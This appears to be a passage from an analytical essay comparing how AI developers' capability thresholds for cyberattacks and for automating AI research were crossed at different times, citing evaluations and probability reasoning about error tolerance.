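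The AI research claim lasted longest mainly because developers set the threshold so high. If the threshold had been meaningful help to researchers, the claim would probably have lapsed by early 2026, when technical workers in METR's survey were already reporting substantial gains. For biology and cyber, the cost and quality of the tests seem to matter more than the threshold.

### Why cyber and AI research diverged

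Hacking and AI research both depend on writing, running and debugging code over many hours, so we might expect the two claims to lapse at about the same time. AISI found similar doubling times for hacking and software tasks. When Astra worked for more than a day to compromise a browser, it showed much of the persistence that research engineering requires. A developer can no longer argue that its models are incapable of automating AI research because they are poor engineers.

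The determinations diverged partly because hacking tolerates failure better than AI research does. An attacker needs only one route into a network and usually knows when they have found it. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). If a research project has 20 stages, and the model has an independent 10% chance of making a serious, unnoticed error in each, only 12% of its projects will be sound (0.9²⁰). Real attacks also have several stages, and defenders may stop an attacker who keeps trying. But many hacking errors are easy to notice because the exploit doesn't run, while a badly chosen experiment can run without any sign of a problem.

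The companies' thresholds widened the gap between cyber and AI research, because OpenAI's Critical level for cyber concerns attacks, while its Critical level for AI self-improvement concerns the whole research process. There is no common scale for comparing these levels, so a model that is Critical for cyber and below High for AI research isn't necessarily further along in cyber.

Developers can also improve one ability more than the other. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, its most capable cyber model at the time, while Zvi describes Opus 5 as lacking the full cyber ability of the Mythos models. If Opus 5 is weaker at cyber because Anthropic avoided some kinds of training, a company could keep improving its models at AI research while limiting their hacking skills. The gap may not last, because a company that uses these models to speed up its work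 will also get better general models sooner, and those will probably be better at hacking unless the company keeps limiting that skill.
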